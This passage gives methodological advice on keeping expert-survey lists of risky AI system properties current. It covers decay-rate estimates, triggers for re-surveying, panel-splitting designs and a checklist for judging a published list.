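The organisers can estimate *r* with a small follow-up. Suppose a few experts review a list of 20 properties after six months and find that two need a new definition or a clearly different score. Then 90% are still current, which implies 81% after a year (0.9 × 0.9). The annual rate is 19%, so the organisers should repeat the study after about a year. This calculation covers only the properties already on the list, so the organisers need to check separately for missing ones.

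A list starts to go out of date as soon as the experts answer. Saeri and colleagues published their results about seven months after the last round. If 40% of a list's entries went out of date each year, a study with the same delay would be due for replacement before it was published.

Repeating the survey on a fixed schedule isn't enough, because expert opinion can change suddenly. In 2016, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In the 2022 survey that date was 2060, but little more than a year later it was 2047. Organisers should therefore also name events that would bring the next round forward, such as a serious incident whose apparent cause is not on the list, or evidence that an indicator no longer measures its property.

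Researchers who repeat the study can invite half of the old panel and an equal number of new people, and keep some questions unchanged. If the returning members change their scores on those questions and the new members give scores similar to theirs, the experts have probably responded to events. If the returning members give the same scores as before but the new members answer differently, the difference probably comes from who is on the panel.

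### Checking a published list

An assessor who is deciding how much weight to give a list can ask:

- What exactly did the respondents rate: properties, risks or something else?
- Has anyone compared two panels, or random halves of one? If not, treat properties with similar scores as tied.
- Would the top five change if one group, such as safety researchers, had been half as large?
- Does each entry come with an account of how the property leads to harm, so that someone could test it?
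- Is there evidence other than opinion for the top entries, such as an experiment that changed only that property?
- If the organisers say that events confirmed the list, did they record beforehand what would count as confirmation, and did they look at systems that caused no harm?
- When did the respondents answer, and what kind of system did they have in mind?
- Which incidents since then had an apparent cause that isn't on the list?
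- Have the organisers given a date for the next revision, or named the events that would bring it forward?
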